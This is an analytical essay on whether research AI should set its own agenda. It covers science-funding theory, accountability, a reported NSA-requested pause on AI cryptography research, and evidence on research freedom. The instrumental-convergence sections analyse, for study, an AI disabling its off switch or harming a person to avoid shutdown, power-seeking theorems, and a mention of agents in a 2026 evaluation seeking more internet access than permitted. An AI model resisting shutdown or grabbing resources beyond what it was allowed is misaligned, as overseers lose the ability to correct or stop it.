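Molecular biology has amply justified Weinberg's confidence, but nuclear energy, his own field, has not. He admitted a bias towards it, and thought that within ten or fifteen years engineers could develop reactors that would draw on an almost unlimited supply of fuel. Such reactors are still rare. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a laboratory for high-energy physics. Weinberg knew that research can have unexpected benefits like this, but thought they were too uncommon to plan around. His example was nuclear magnetic resonance, whose discoverers could not have guessed how useful it would be to chemists.

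He applied his criteria only to "Big Science", meaning research that makes serious demands on society's resources. He was happy for the public to support cheap, competent research even when it had no visible use.

### Kitcher's ideal discussion

Weinberg admitted that he couldn't say who should define the values for judging a field's benefit to society. The philosopher Philip Kitcher offered an answer in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science well ordered when its agenda matches the one that representatives of different points of view would reach in an ideal discussion. The representatives start with their own preferences, then revise them after learning from experts what research might achieve and hearing what other people need. Experts then estimate how likely various projects are to serve the resulting aims and what they would cost. The representatives also set moral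 limits on research methods, such as what researchers may do to human subjects.

Kitcher judged a research agenda by whether fully informed representatives of everyone affected would choose it after discussion. He did not want the public to vote on grant applications. Voters who had not been through such a discussion might refuse to fund a line of research simply because nobody had explained it to them. No country can hold the full discussion, so people can always disagree about how it would have ended. The standard is more useful for spotting bad agendas than for writing good ones. If the diseases of poor countries cause much of the world's suffering but attract little of its research money, it is hard to believe that such representatives would have chosen that allocation.

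### People set the goals, agents choose the methods

Törnberg draws on Kitcher in adapting the bargain to AI. Under his principle of "human direction and delegated autonomy", people choose collective goals and acceptable risks, and agents work out how to reach the goals. He thinks this could divide the work more cleanly than grants do. A grant panel has to judge the problem, the method and the applicant together, because capable researchers are scarce and each can do only certain things. If AI researchers were plentiful, a public body could fund a goal, let agents try competing approaches, and reward progress that others could confirm.

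This gives agents less autonomy than the original bargain gave scientists, who chose many of their own problems. It also matters who sets the goals. At present those people mostly work for AI companies and answer to investors, so an operator can keep full human control of its research AI without giving the public any control. This difficulty is similar to the one that concerned Truman. Törnberg argues that those in charge must be accountable to the people their decisions affect, and he accepts that no experiment on agents can establish whether a goal is legitimate.

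A defender of self-direction would reply that fixed goals reward narrow optimisation. Suppose a system has 100 hours of computing time and earns a point for each hour it spends on its assigned target, but nothing for following up an odd result. It will spend all 100 hours on the target, even if the odd result is worth ten times as much to science. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed more generally in 1991 that when someone can measure only one of the tasks they delegate, stronger rewards for that task may draw effort away from the others.

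Thomas Edison similarly passed over a strange effect he noticed when he heated a filament in a vacuum. He wrote it down and went back to his work on electric light. Stokes repeats the economist Nathan Rosenberg's remark that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect. But because Edison kept a record, others could follow it up, and the effect later became the basis of the vacuum tube. A goal-directed system that had to report its anomalies would lose less than the objection suggests, provided somebody read the reports.

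In response to the objection, Törnberg wants time for open-ended exploration and a way for people to revise the goals, but he doesn't say how much exploration to allow. One option, based on Weinberg's exemption for cheap research, is to let agents choose their own problems within a small computing budget and make them justify anything larger. This would limit waste but not danger, because research that uses little computing can still lead to harmful discoveries.

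### Whether science needs autonomous AI at all

Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, would not go nearly as far as Törnberg's arrangement. *Does science need autonomous AI?* (Hosseini, 2026) considers the claims that autonomous systems will speed up discovery, cut its costs and help with urgent problems such as climate change, and finds none convincing. Estimates of savings tend to leave out the costs of developing the systems, supervising them and redoing faulty work. The systems also produce a lot of poor output that people have to sort. Hosseini argues that we already know enough to act on climate change but are short of policy and conservation.

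The argument about climate resembles one Weinberg made in a sequel to his essay, that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same end. A government that wanted to slow population growth in India, for example, could pay for research into better contraceptives or hand out existing ones. Hosseini's comparison is persuasive for cutting emissions with today's technology, but less so for a cheaper battery, which no policy can supply unless someone invents it. He lists the costs of autonomous research but gives no figures for them.

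He would prefer "AI in the loop", in which people do the research and AI checks and strengthens it. Robin's proposal to use ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for a different eye disease is an awkward case for his view, because nobody had thought of that use before. But people chose the disease and ran the experiments, so he could answer that Robin's success shows AI is more valuable as a helper than as an autonomous researcher. He also worries that if people only verify what machines produce, they will lose control over what counts as science, and that the companies that own the machines will benefit most.

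### Who answers for the work

Hosseini also co-wrote the fullest argument that research AI can't be held to account, *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026). The paper argues that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she caused it, had a duty concerning it, and is a moral agent, someone who can understand a duty and act because of it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage but isn't to blame, though the parent who should have been watching may be.

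They put research AI in the child's position. It causes things to happen, but they see too little evidence that it has the consciousness, self-awareness or moral emotions they think moral understanding requires. It therefore can't be an author, because an author has to answer for the work if the data turn out to be false. They would hold the human scientist responsible even for results a system fabricated, because otherwise, they argue, nobody would be responsible. By contrast, universities don't usually hold laboratory heads fully responsible for a student's misconduct.

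They consider the objection that a system might do nearly everything while the human only reads the paper, which would leave no one who deserves to be its author. They reply that people should then contribute more, preferably from the beginning, and accept losing some of the speed that made the system attractive. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers would grant current systems a degree of moral agency. The practical case for having a human answer for the work doesn't depend on settling that question, because a university can discipline a scientist but has no obvious way to discipline a model.

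A person can be accountable for a research AI without choosing every problem it works on, just as a charity can answer to its donors for a grant without choosing the scientist's experiments. This kind of accountability requires someone who has agreed to answer for the system, can see what it is doing and can stop it. But some problems are dangerous to work on at all, such as research that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a supervisor first learns of such a project when the system hands over the finished paper, it is too late to stop the work.

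### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026, the US government tried to restrict a line of AI research because of what it might reveal. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

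The statement did not mention a pause. However, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, according to the Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive research and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules.

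The case for government intervention here is strong. The companies had told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Breaking it would harm anyone with a bank account or a medical record, and a scientist's freedom to choose problems has never included a right to impose that risk on others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions.

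Critics doubt that a pause can work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, since nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving attempts to break them.

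Even a temporary pause could give banks and governments useful time to replace vulnerable systems. The two companies now plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. But while the search is on hold, defenders also learn less about which systems are weak. So the value of the delay depends on how fast defenders move and how close their rivals are, and outsiders can't judge either very well while the findings are secret.

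The request is a weaker example of accountability. The NSA answers to the President, which would have met Truman's main objection, but the discussions stayed secret for months. VandeHei, who broadly approves of what the government did, compares its scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. Kitcher's ideal would require a role in the decision for the people whose data were at risk, but they had none. The NSA also has an interest of its own, because it breaks codes and would benefit from seeing new methods first. Weinberg made much the same complaint about panels of physicists who judged physics.

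If the reports are right, the companies could stop quickly because people still decide what their models work on. A research AI that chose its own problems across mathematics would be harder to keep away from a forbidden subject. It might find a weakness in a cipher while studying prime numbers for some other reason. Its operator would then have to recognise the weakness before the AI passed the result on.

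## Whether scientists' pursuit of resources is reassuring or a warning

Research costs money, whoever chooses the problems. A scientist who only wants to know how a protein folds will also want a better microscope, an assistant and a grant to pay for both. Science has flourished even though scientists seek resources, which is reassuring. But few scientists set out to become fundraisers. They raise money because they need it to answer their questions, and an AI with a research goal might seek resources for the same reason, with fewer scruples.

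### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for pessimism in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These drives don't require hunger or ambition. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot built only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It would play better with more computing power, and with money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers, rob banks and stop anyone from unplugging it, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

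The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom (2012) held that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental ones. He also held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an intelligent machine won't necessarily have decent goals.

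In one of the best-known illustrations, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The machine might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Its goal is innocent, and a human mathematician might well want more computing time for the same reason, but she would apply for it rather than seize it.

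Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this intuition into a model. They divided a simplified universe into regions. The agent's score depends on the state of some regions but not others, and it can gather resources in one region and use them in another. Suppose it can build solar panels in a region that doesn't affect its score, and the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Building them never lowers the score, because the agent can leave the extra energy unused, and it raises the score whenever that energy makes a better plan possible elsewhere. The agent will therefore tend to take what resources it can unless its goals give it a specific reason not to.

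### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the argument with a single errand. In September 2019 he debated it on Facebook with Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. LeCun and Zador had just published an article together called "Don't Fear the Terminator". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to find common ground. The exchange is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

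Russell described a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. Even without hatred or a survival instinct, the machine's best plan then includes pressing the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere.

The same arithmetic applies if the machine only disables its own off switch. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and will certainly succeed unless someone switches it off, which has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1.0 if it disables the switch first. Its designers can remove this incentive by adding a penalty of more than 0.1 for disabling the switch. A penalty of 0.2, for example, reduces the expected reward for disabling it to 0.8, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone.

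A penalty for disabling the off switch must be at least the chance of interference multiplied by the reward at stake. A penalty of 0.2 is ample for a robot fetching coffee but too small for a discovery worth 100, where a 10% chance of shutdown makes disabling the switch worth 10. The penalty also covers only the actions its designers thought of. Zador doubted that violence would be a robot's best plan, since an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

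Russell would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a research AI assigns a 70% chance to people welcoming an experiment, which would be worth 1, and a 30% chance to their regretting it, which would be worth −1. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If someone who knows whether people would welcome the experiment can switch the AI off first, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 0.7, so the AI has a reason not to disable its off switch.

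This depends on the person's judgement. If she makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, whether the experiment is good or bad, the advantage disappears. If she is wrong more often than that, the system would expect to do better by ignoring her. A supervisor might easily be that unreliable about an experiment that the system designed and she only half understands. Funders have the same difficulty with scientists, but a funder can stop paying whether or not the scientist thinks the decision is wise.

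### What Turner's theorem proves

Russell made up an environment to suit his argument, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many goals would give an agent incentives similar to those in his example across a wide class of environments. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent has a finite number of states and chooses actions that lead to the next state with known probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes reward over time.

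They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With ten such states, its power is 10/11.

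Under the theorem, keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions. An agent that must end up permanently in one of three places (shut down, in room A or in room B) illustrates what "most" means. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these places in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 and is the best choice in two of them, while one of the rooms is better in the other four. With 99 rooms and one shutdown state, the agent would do best to avoid shutdown in 99% of the arrangements.

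Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of counting works for any reward function, provided the environment has a symmetry in which the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another. Environments in which someone can shut the agent down often have this symmetry, because shutdown leads to one permanent state and staying on leads to many. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies sees one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of situations.

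The theorem that Turner and colleagues prove covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and laboratories are never fully observable. The theorem concerns options and shutdown. The claim that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture they add at the end. They also construct an environment where moving to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals, and they say they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

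Researchers have since tried to extend the theory to trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that an agent whose learned goal is consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. It also cites Turner's own argument that trained systems don't generally optimise the reward used to train them. If he is right, a theorem about optimising reward may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

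The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a sharper objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and rooms A and B remain, the same counting sends the agent to Dreamland in 98% of arrangements. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can easily fix the problem by replacing shutdown with Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would regard 98 ways of counting sheep as much the same, it is hard to see why the number of rooms should make it avoid shutdown.

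This seems right as a criticism of counting goals, since nobody picks a machine's goals at random and designers at least try to choose good ones. But the argument that research AI would benefit from resources doesn't depend on counting goals, as the rising scores of The AI Scientist's papers showed.

### Horns and brakes

LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". LeCun added that orangutans are intelligent but don't try to dominate one another, because they aren't social animals. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine must be ambitious. But Russell's coffee machine disables the person without any drive to dominate.

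LeCun's better argument was that designers can include safeguards in a machine's objective. He compared Russell's machine to a car without brakes, which would be dangerous but nobody would be stupid enough to build. If the safeguards proved inadequate, people could add new terms to the objective, much as societies pass new laws. As a last resort, they could build another machine solely to stop the dangerous one. He expected the second machine to win if both had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

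Russell answered with LeCun's own example of Facebook, which had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks several years earlier, after side effects emerged. LeCun saw this as ordinary maintenance, while Russell saw a very powerful system that had run on the wrong objective. Both descriptions are accurate, but Facebook could correct its software because the software did nothing to prevent it. Omohundro's chess robot would resist even a harmless correction that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. LeCun's plan to add terms to the objective later therefore works only if the machine's first objective already lets people change it.

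Bengio thought the two sides might partly disagree about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' values right, while Russell would not be when the remaining risk was existential. He also worried that mistakes are more harmful when more powerful agents make them. A badly designed incentive for one person does limited, local harm, but the same mistake in a large company or a very capable AI system could threaten a whole society.

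### From useful to catastrophic

People who find scientists reassuring are usually not denying that money helps with research. Thorstad makes their position clearer by separating three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together:

- Resources would help an agent to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will in fact pursue resources.
- They will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

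He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people pursue power in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

Even the modest claim that resources are useful only partly predicts what an agent will seek. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a version of this claim, but proves that we can't always say which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing its final goals. Given a choice between a year of computing time and a laboratory robot, a system that studies prime numbers should take the computing time, while one that studies proteins might prefer the robot. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents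 with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow likewise finds that instrumental rationality favours some kinds of choice even when an agent's desires are random. Such agents tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this would lead to disempowering humanity, because a world with fewer agents to deal with might offer fewer options. This gives a system reason for restraint only if it gains more from dealing with people than from controlling them.

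Scientists constantly pursue grants, which supports the claim that capable researchers will seek resources, but they don't try to disempower anyone to get them. This fits Thorstad's distinctions and gives no direct support to the catastrophic claim. It doesn't refute that claim either, because Thorstad's law-abiding philosopher has other values that outweigh the money, and someone has to show that a research AI has them too.

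Thorstad offers some evidence that language models understand morality well enough to avoid taking a badly worded goal literally. Russell once imagined a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best available, and it refused on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and prevent suffering. This is a good answer to stories in which the machine misunderstands its instructions. But a system may understand that an action is wrong and still take it, as an embezzler can, and the refusal doesn't show what a system would do when it has access to something useful. During an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, agents worked hard to get themselves better internet access than their operators had given them.

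Thorstad is right that a claim about the end of human control needs a correspondingly strong argument. But an operator deciding how large a budget to give a system can reasonably limit it without proof that the system is dangerous, just as a bank can keep a new employee out of the vault without proof that he is a thief. The operator also has reason to worry about much smaller harms, such as a system taking processors that another team needs. Such harms require only that the system pursue resources and give little weight to who loses them.

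### Work with no last day

LeCun also argued that once the robot in the coffee example has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to survive and people can turn it off. He is right about a single errand, but a standing research agenda is never finished, so a robot pursuing one would always have a reason to survive.

Suppose a research AI receives a reward of 1 for each month of work, and each month begins with a 10% chance that someone shuts it down for good. Over 100 months, its expected reward is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 9. If it disabled its off switch at the start, it would receive 100. A penalty for disabling the switch would have to exceed about 91 to remove the motive to do so, compared with 0.1 in the coffee example.

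The operator could divide the agenda into separate one-month tasks and reward the system only for the current one, which would reduce the necessary penalty back to 0.1. Funders do something similar with fixed-term grants, but scientists start looking for the next grant long before the current one runs out, because they care about the work beyond it. Short tasks would restrain a system only if it were indifferent to what came after them, and that indifference is hard to combine with the lasting purpose that Asaria and colleagues want to give research agents.

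### Motives or circumstances

Whether scientists' example is reassuring depends on why they don't take more resources. Imagine a scientist who could secretly use a shared instrument during another group's hours. Let B be how much she would gain, M how much doing so would trouble her conscience, q the chance that someone catches her, and F how much getting caught would harm her. She will leave the instrument alone if M + qF is greater than B.

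If B is 10, F is 100 and q is 20%, the threat of punishment counts for 20 and restrains her even if she has no conscience. If q falls to 5%, the threat counts for only 5, and she will behave well only if M is greater than 5. Thorstad and LeCun both find the human example reassuring, but they explain it in nearly opposite ways. Thorstad's bank example supposes that he could get away with it, which sets q to zero, so his restraint comes entirely from M. LeCun relied much more on qF. He said that laws lead people to adopt "don't steal" as an instrumental goal to avoid punishment, though he also mentioned education and the desire for social acceptance.

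Omohundro's comparison of his chess robot to a "human sociopath" gives some support to the view that motives matter. He quotes estimates that sociopaths make up 4% of the population but more than half of the people convicted of serious crimes. If so, a sociopath is at least 24 times as likely as anyone else to have such a conviction, although both live under the same laws. Comparing these conviction rates is partly circular, because psychologists consider a history of lawbreaking when they diagnose sociopathy. Omohundro wants designers to give machines cooperative goals, and he also wants societies to police them.

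If scientists behave well mainly because of their circumstances, an AI's operator could try to reproduce those circumstances with budgets, logs and inspections, without knowing what the AI values. But such restraints weaken as an agent becomes more powerful. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, agents trade and cooperate only while this brings them more than they could take by force. An agent with a good chance of gaining the nearly absolute power that Tarsney describes would have little to fear from being caught. No scientist has ever been in that position, so the history of science can't show how well a scientist's motives would restrain them there.

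If scientists behave well mainly because of their motives, their example is reassuring only about a research AI that shares those motives. To establish that it does, the operator would need evidence from situations where the system could take more than its share of resources at little risk. Judging scientists' motives requires the same kind of evidence, because a conscientious laboratory head and a merely cautious one would behave alike in a field where everyone watches the instruments. Competition between laboratories is therefore most informative about motives in cases where nobody was watching.

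## Whether freedom improves discovery

An operator has little reason to accept the risks of a self-directing research AI unless self-direction leads to better research. Economists can't rerun the history of science without freedom, but they have compared the results of scientists whose funders give them very different amounts of it.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and urged him to drop it. The NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a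 Nobel Prize for the work.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, begin with this story because Capecchi took a gamble that the rules discouraged. Without good data by the deadline, he would have lost his funding. One success is weak evidence, since nobody collects the stories of scientists who ignored their reviewers and got nowhere. To find out whether gentler rules lead to more successful gambles, the three economists compared NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that urges its scientists to take risks. The two funders differ in several ways at once:

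| | Standard NIH grant | Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three years | Five years |
| First review | As strict as later ones | Lenient |
| After a failed review | The money stops | Two more years of reduced support |
| Feedback | Some, of varying depth | Detailed, from leading scientists |
| What the money supports | A particular project | The scientist, who may change direction |

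The comparison covers 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants. The Hughes investigators started with stronger records. They had already published an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1% of their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of appointment, p, from her earlier papers, funding and other traits. They gave each prize winner a weight proportional to p/(1 − p). A winner with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance, so the comparison relies mostly on prize winners who resembled Hughes investigators. They dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group and measured how much the output of the rest changed after the appointments.

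By this method, a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also moved into newer topics and repeated fewer of their old ones. The 97% figure is the largest and the least certain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 23% to 215%, and simpler methods applied to the same scientists give estimates from 44% to 162%. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true". Even an increase at the low end of these ranges would matter to a funder, though.

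If freedom works by encouraging gambles, it should also produce more failures. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked below the least-cited paper its author had published before the appointment. Hughes investigators published about 35% more flops than the prize winners. The economists take this as a sign that the investigators took bigger risks, because merely selecting the best scientists would not lead to more failures. But the investigators also published more papers overall, by about a quarter in the most comparable estimate, so each paper was only slightly more likely to flop. This weakens the evidence from flops, and the case that the investigators did bolder research depends more on their change of topics.

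The committee may also have recognised scientists who were about to branch out anyway, and adjusting for their past papers cannot rule that out. Hughes investigators had generous budgets on top of any NIH grants and fewer applications to write. Per dollar, they published no more papers than the NIH's scientists did. A funder might accept that if it wants a few great discoveries rather than the most research for its budget. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that their results would hold for less exceptional scientists, and they point out that detailed feedback takes leading scientists a lot of time.

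Suppose an ordinary project reliably yields a result worth 1, while a bold one takes five years and has a 20% chance of a result worth 10. The bold project is worth twice as much on average, but a scientist who must show results after three years will choose the ordinary one. She might choose the bold project if her funder gave her five years, even if the funder had picked both projects for her. A long horizon could therefore produce much of the Hughes effect without any self-direction, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

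The timing fits this explanation. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who checked after three years would have seen no benefit from the programme. The institute trusted its investigators for a long period, then judged their results fairly strictly. About 15% lost their appointments at the first review, where their recent papers had no measurable effect on the decision. At the second review, 28% of those who remained lost theirs, and investigators with more papers were more likely to survive.

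### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Funders who want research on a neglected subject can request it and offer money. The economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the NIH did this. Most applied only if the subject was already close to their own. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to the requested subject affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered also mattered, but much less.

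Myers also estimated that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which he describes as a qualitatively small difference, would take a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year. The estimate appears in the abstract of his working paper, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

Myers's working paper found that directed and undirected research have quite similar costs and benefits. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), is more favourable to direction and estimates that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them. A funder can therefore choose a subject and pick among the able scientists who already work near it, without forcing anyone to change fields.

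Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that new work tends to have less impact the further it is from its author's earlier research. This held across fields, career stages and kinds of funding. Some of these scientists may have changed direction because their earlier work was failing, which would make changing direction look worse than it is.

The penalty for changing fields applies even to doctoral applicants. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a doctorate outside the field they trained in are less likely to be admitted. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, so part of it comes from the doubts of the people who judge applications. But those who enrol are also less likely to graduate, and no more likely than other students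 to produce exceptional work, so universities may be partly right to hesitate over admitting them.

### Freedom as part of the pay

Freedom can also help science by making the job more attractive. Scott Stern tested this in "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004) by comparing different job offers made to the same biologist after postdoctoral training. Comparing salaries across scientists would have been misleading, because the best ones can often demand both more money and more freedom. Employers who let researchers take part in open science, for example by publishing their results, offered noticeably less money.

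Stern's biologists were giving up pay for a place in the scientific community, which is not quite the same as choosing their own problems. His sample was also small and came from one field. Still, the study shows how freedom could increase discovery without improving anyone's choice of problem. Suppose a laboratory has $400,000 for salaries. If scientists will accept $80,000 instead of $100,000 for more freedom, it can hire five instead of four. It will do more research even if they choose problems no better than those a director would have chosen.

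The Hughes programme probably benefited from the same attraction. Its 73 investigators trained 83 young scientists who later won one of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners in the comparison group trained 90. Azoulay and colleagues think students with a taste for exploration may have sought out Hughes laboratories. If so, some of the programme's apparent effect on creativity could come from the students who joined these laboratories rather than from the freedom given to the investigators who ran them.

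### What directed research has achieved

The United States ran its largest experiment in directing research during the Second World War, when Vannevar Bush's agency signed thousands of contracts with companies and universities to solve military problems. In "America, Jump-Started" (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies that received much of this money with those that received little. After the war, the places with more contracts had more patents and more high-technology jobs, and their lead lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention overall also shifted towards the technologies the agency had funded.

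This is impressive evidence that directed research can have benefits beyond its immediate task. Places with strong laboratories were more likely to get contracts, but Gross and Sampat could check whether those places were already pulling ahead before the war. The effect of direction is harder to separate from the effect of money. The government spent far more on research than it ever had, and nobody knows what the same laboratories would have done with an equal sum and no instructions. Patent counts also favour the practical work the military wanted.

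The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for the forerunner of the internet, is the usual model for mission-led research in peacetime. Its programme managers are technical experts who serve for a few years. They choose an ambitious goal, select the teams, and can move money away from a team that is not making progress. Most evidence for DARPA's approach comes from histories of its successes, which have the same weakness as Capecchi's story. DARPA is also a mixed example because its managers have a great deal of self-direction, while the scientists they fund have much less.

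Evidence on DARPA's imitators is somewhat better. Anna Goldstein and colleagues (2020) studied start-ups funded by ARPA-E, an American energy agency that copied DARPA's methods. These companies patented more than similar start-ups did, but had no clear advantage in raising money or finding a buyer.

US Air Force competitions provide a closer test of how much a funder should specify. The Air Force first ran competitions that told small companies what to develop, and later added open ones in which companies could propose anything they thought it could use. "Opening up Military Innovation" (2021), by Sabrina Howell and colleagues, compares companies that barely won an award with companies that barely lost. Winning an open competition helped a company attract investors and later sell to the military, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. The open competitions also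 attracted younger companies that had never worked for the Air Force, so part of the benefit of openness again came from a different set of applicants. Even the open competitions gave companies some direction, because they had to propose something for the Air Force to use.

Open-ended grants have produced successes that no mission would have included. Azoulay and Li, in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe a National Science Foundation grant to a young professor, Ronald Rivest, titled "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used it to develop RSA, a cipher that later made it safe to shop on the internet. The foundation did not have this use in mind. Few people in the 1970s would have named secure online shopping as a national need, and missions work best on problems that somebody has already recognised, such as treating infected wounds.

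### Which causes a machine could share

The human evidence favours giving proven scientists a long period of freedom, but estimates of the benefit combine several causes, some of which don't apply to machines. An operator doesn't have to recruit research AI or persuade it to accept a lower salary. If freedom helped mainly by attracting talented people and keeping them motivated, that is no reason to give an AI system the same freedom, unless someone shows that it works better on problems it chooses itself.

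Another reason to let human scientists choose their own problems is that they can't easily switch fields. There is little point in assigning a biologist to a problem she has no training in. A language model has read papers from most fields, and its operator can give it a new subject by changing a few lines of instructions. In this respect, research AI should be much easier to direct than a scientist.

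The value of patience carries over from human scientists to research AI, because an experiment that takes five days to show anything will look like a failure after three, whether a person or an AI runs it. But the operator can allow that time without letting the system choose the problem.

The best remaining argument for freedom is that the person doing the research knows most about what to try next. This doesn't depend on human psychology, and it could apply to any researcher who has just watched an experiment fail. Two lines of research in 2026 tested it on AI, one with scored problems and the other with unscored ones.

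### Agents with a scoreboard

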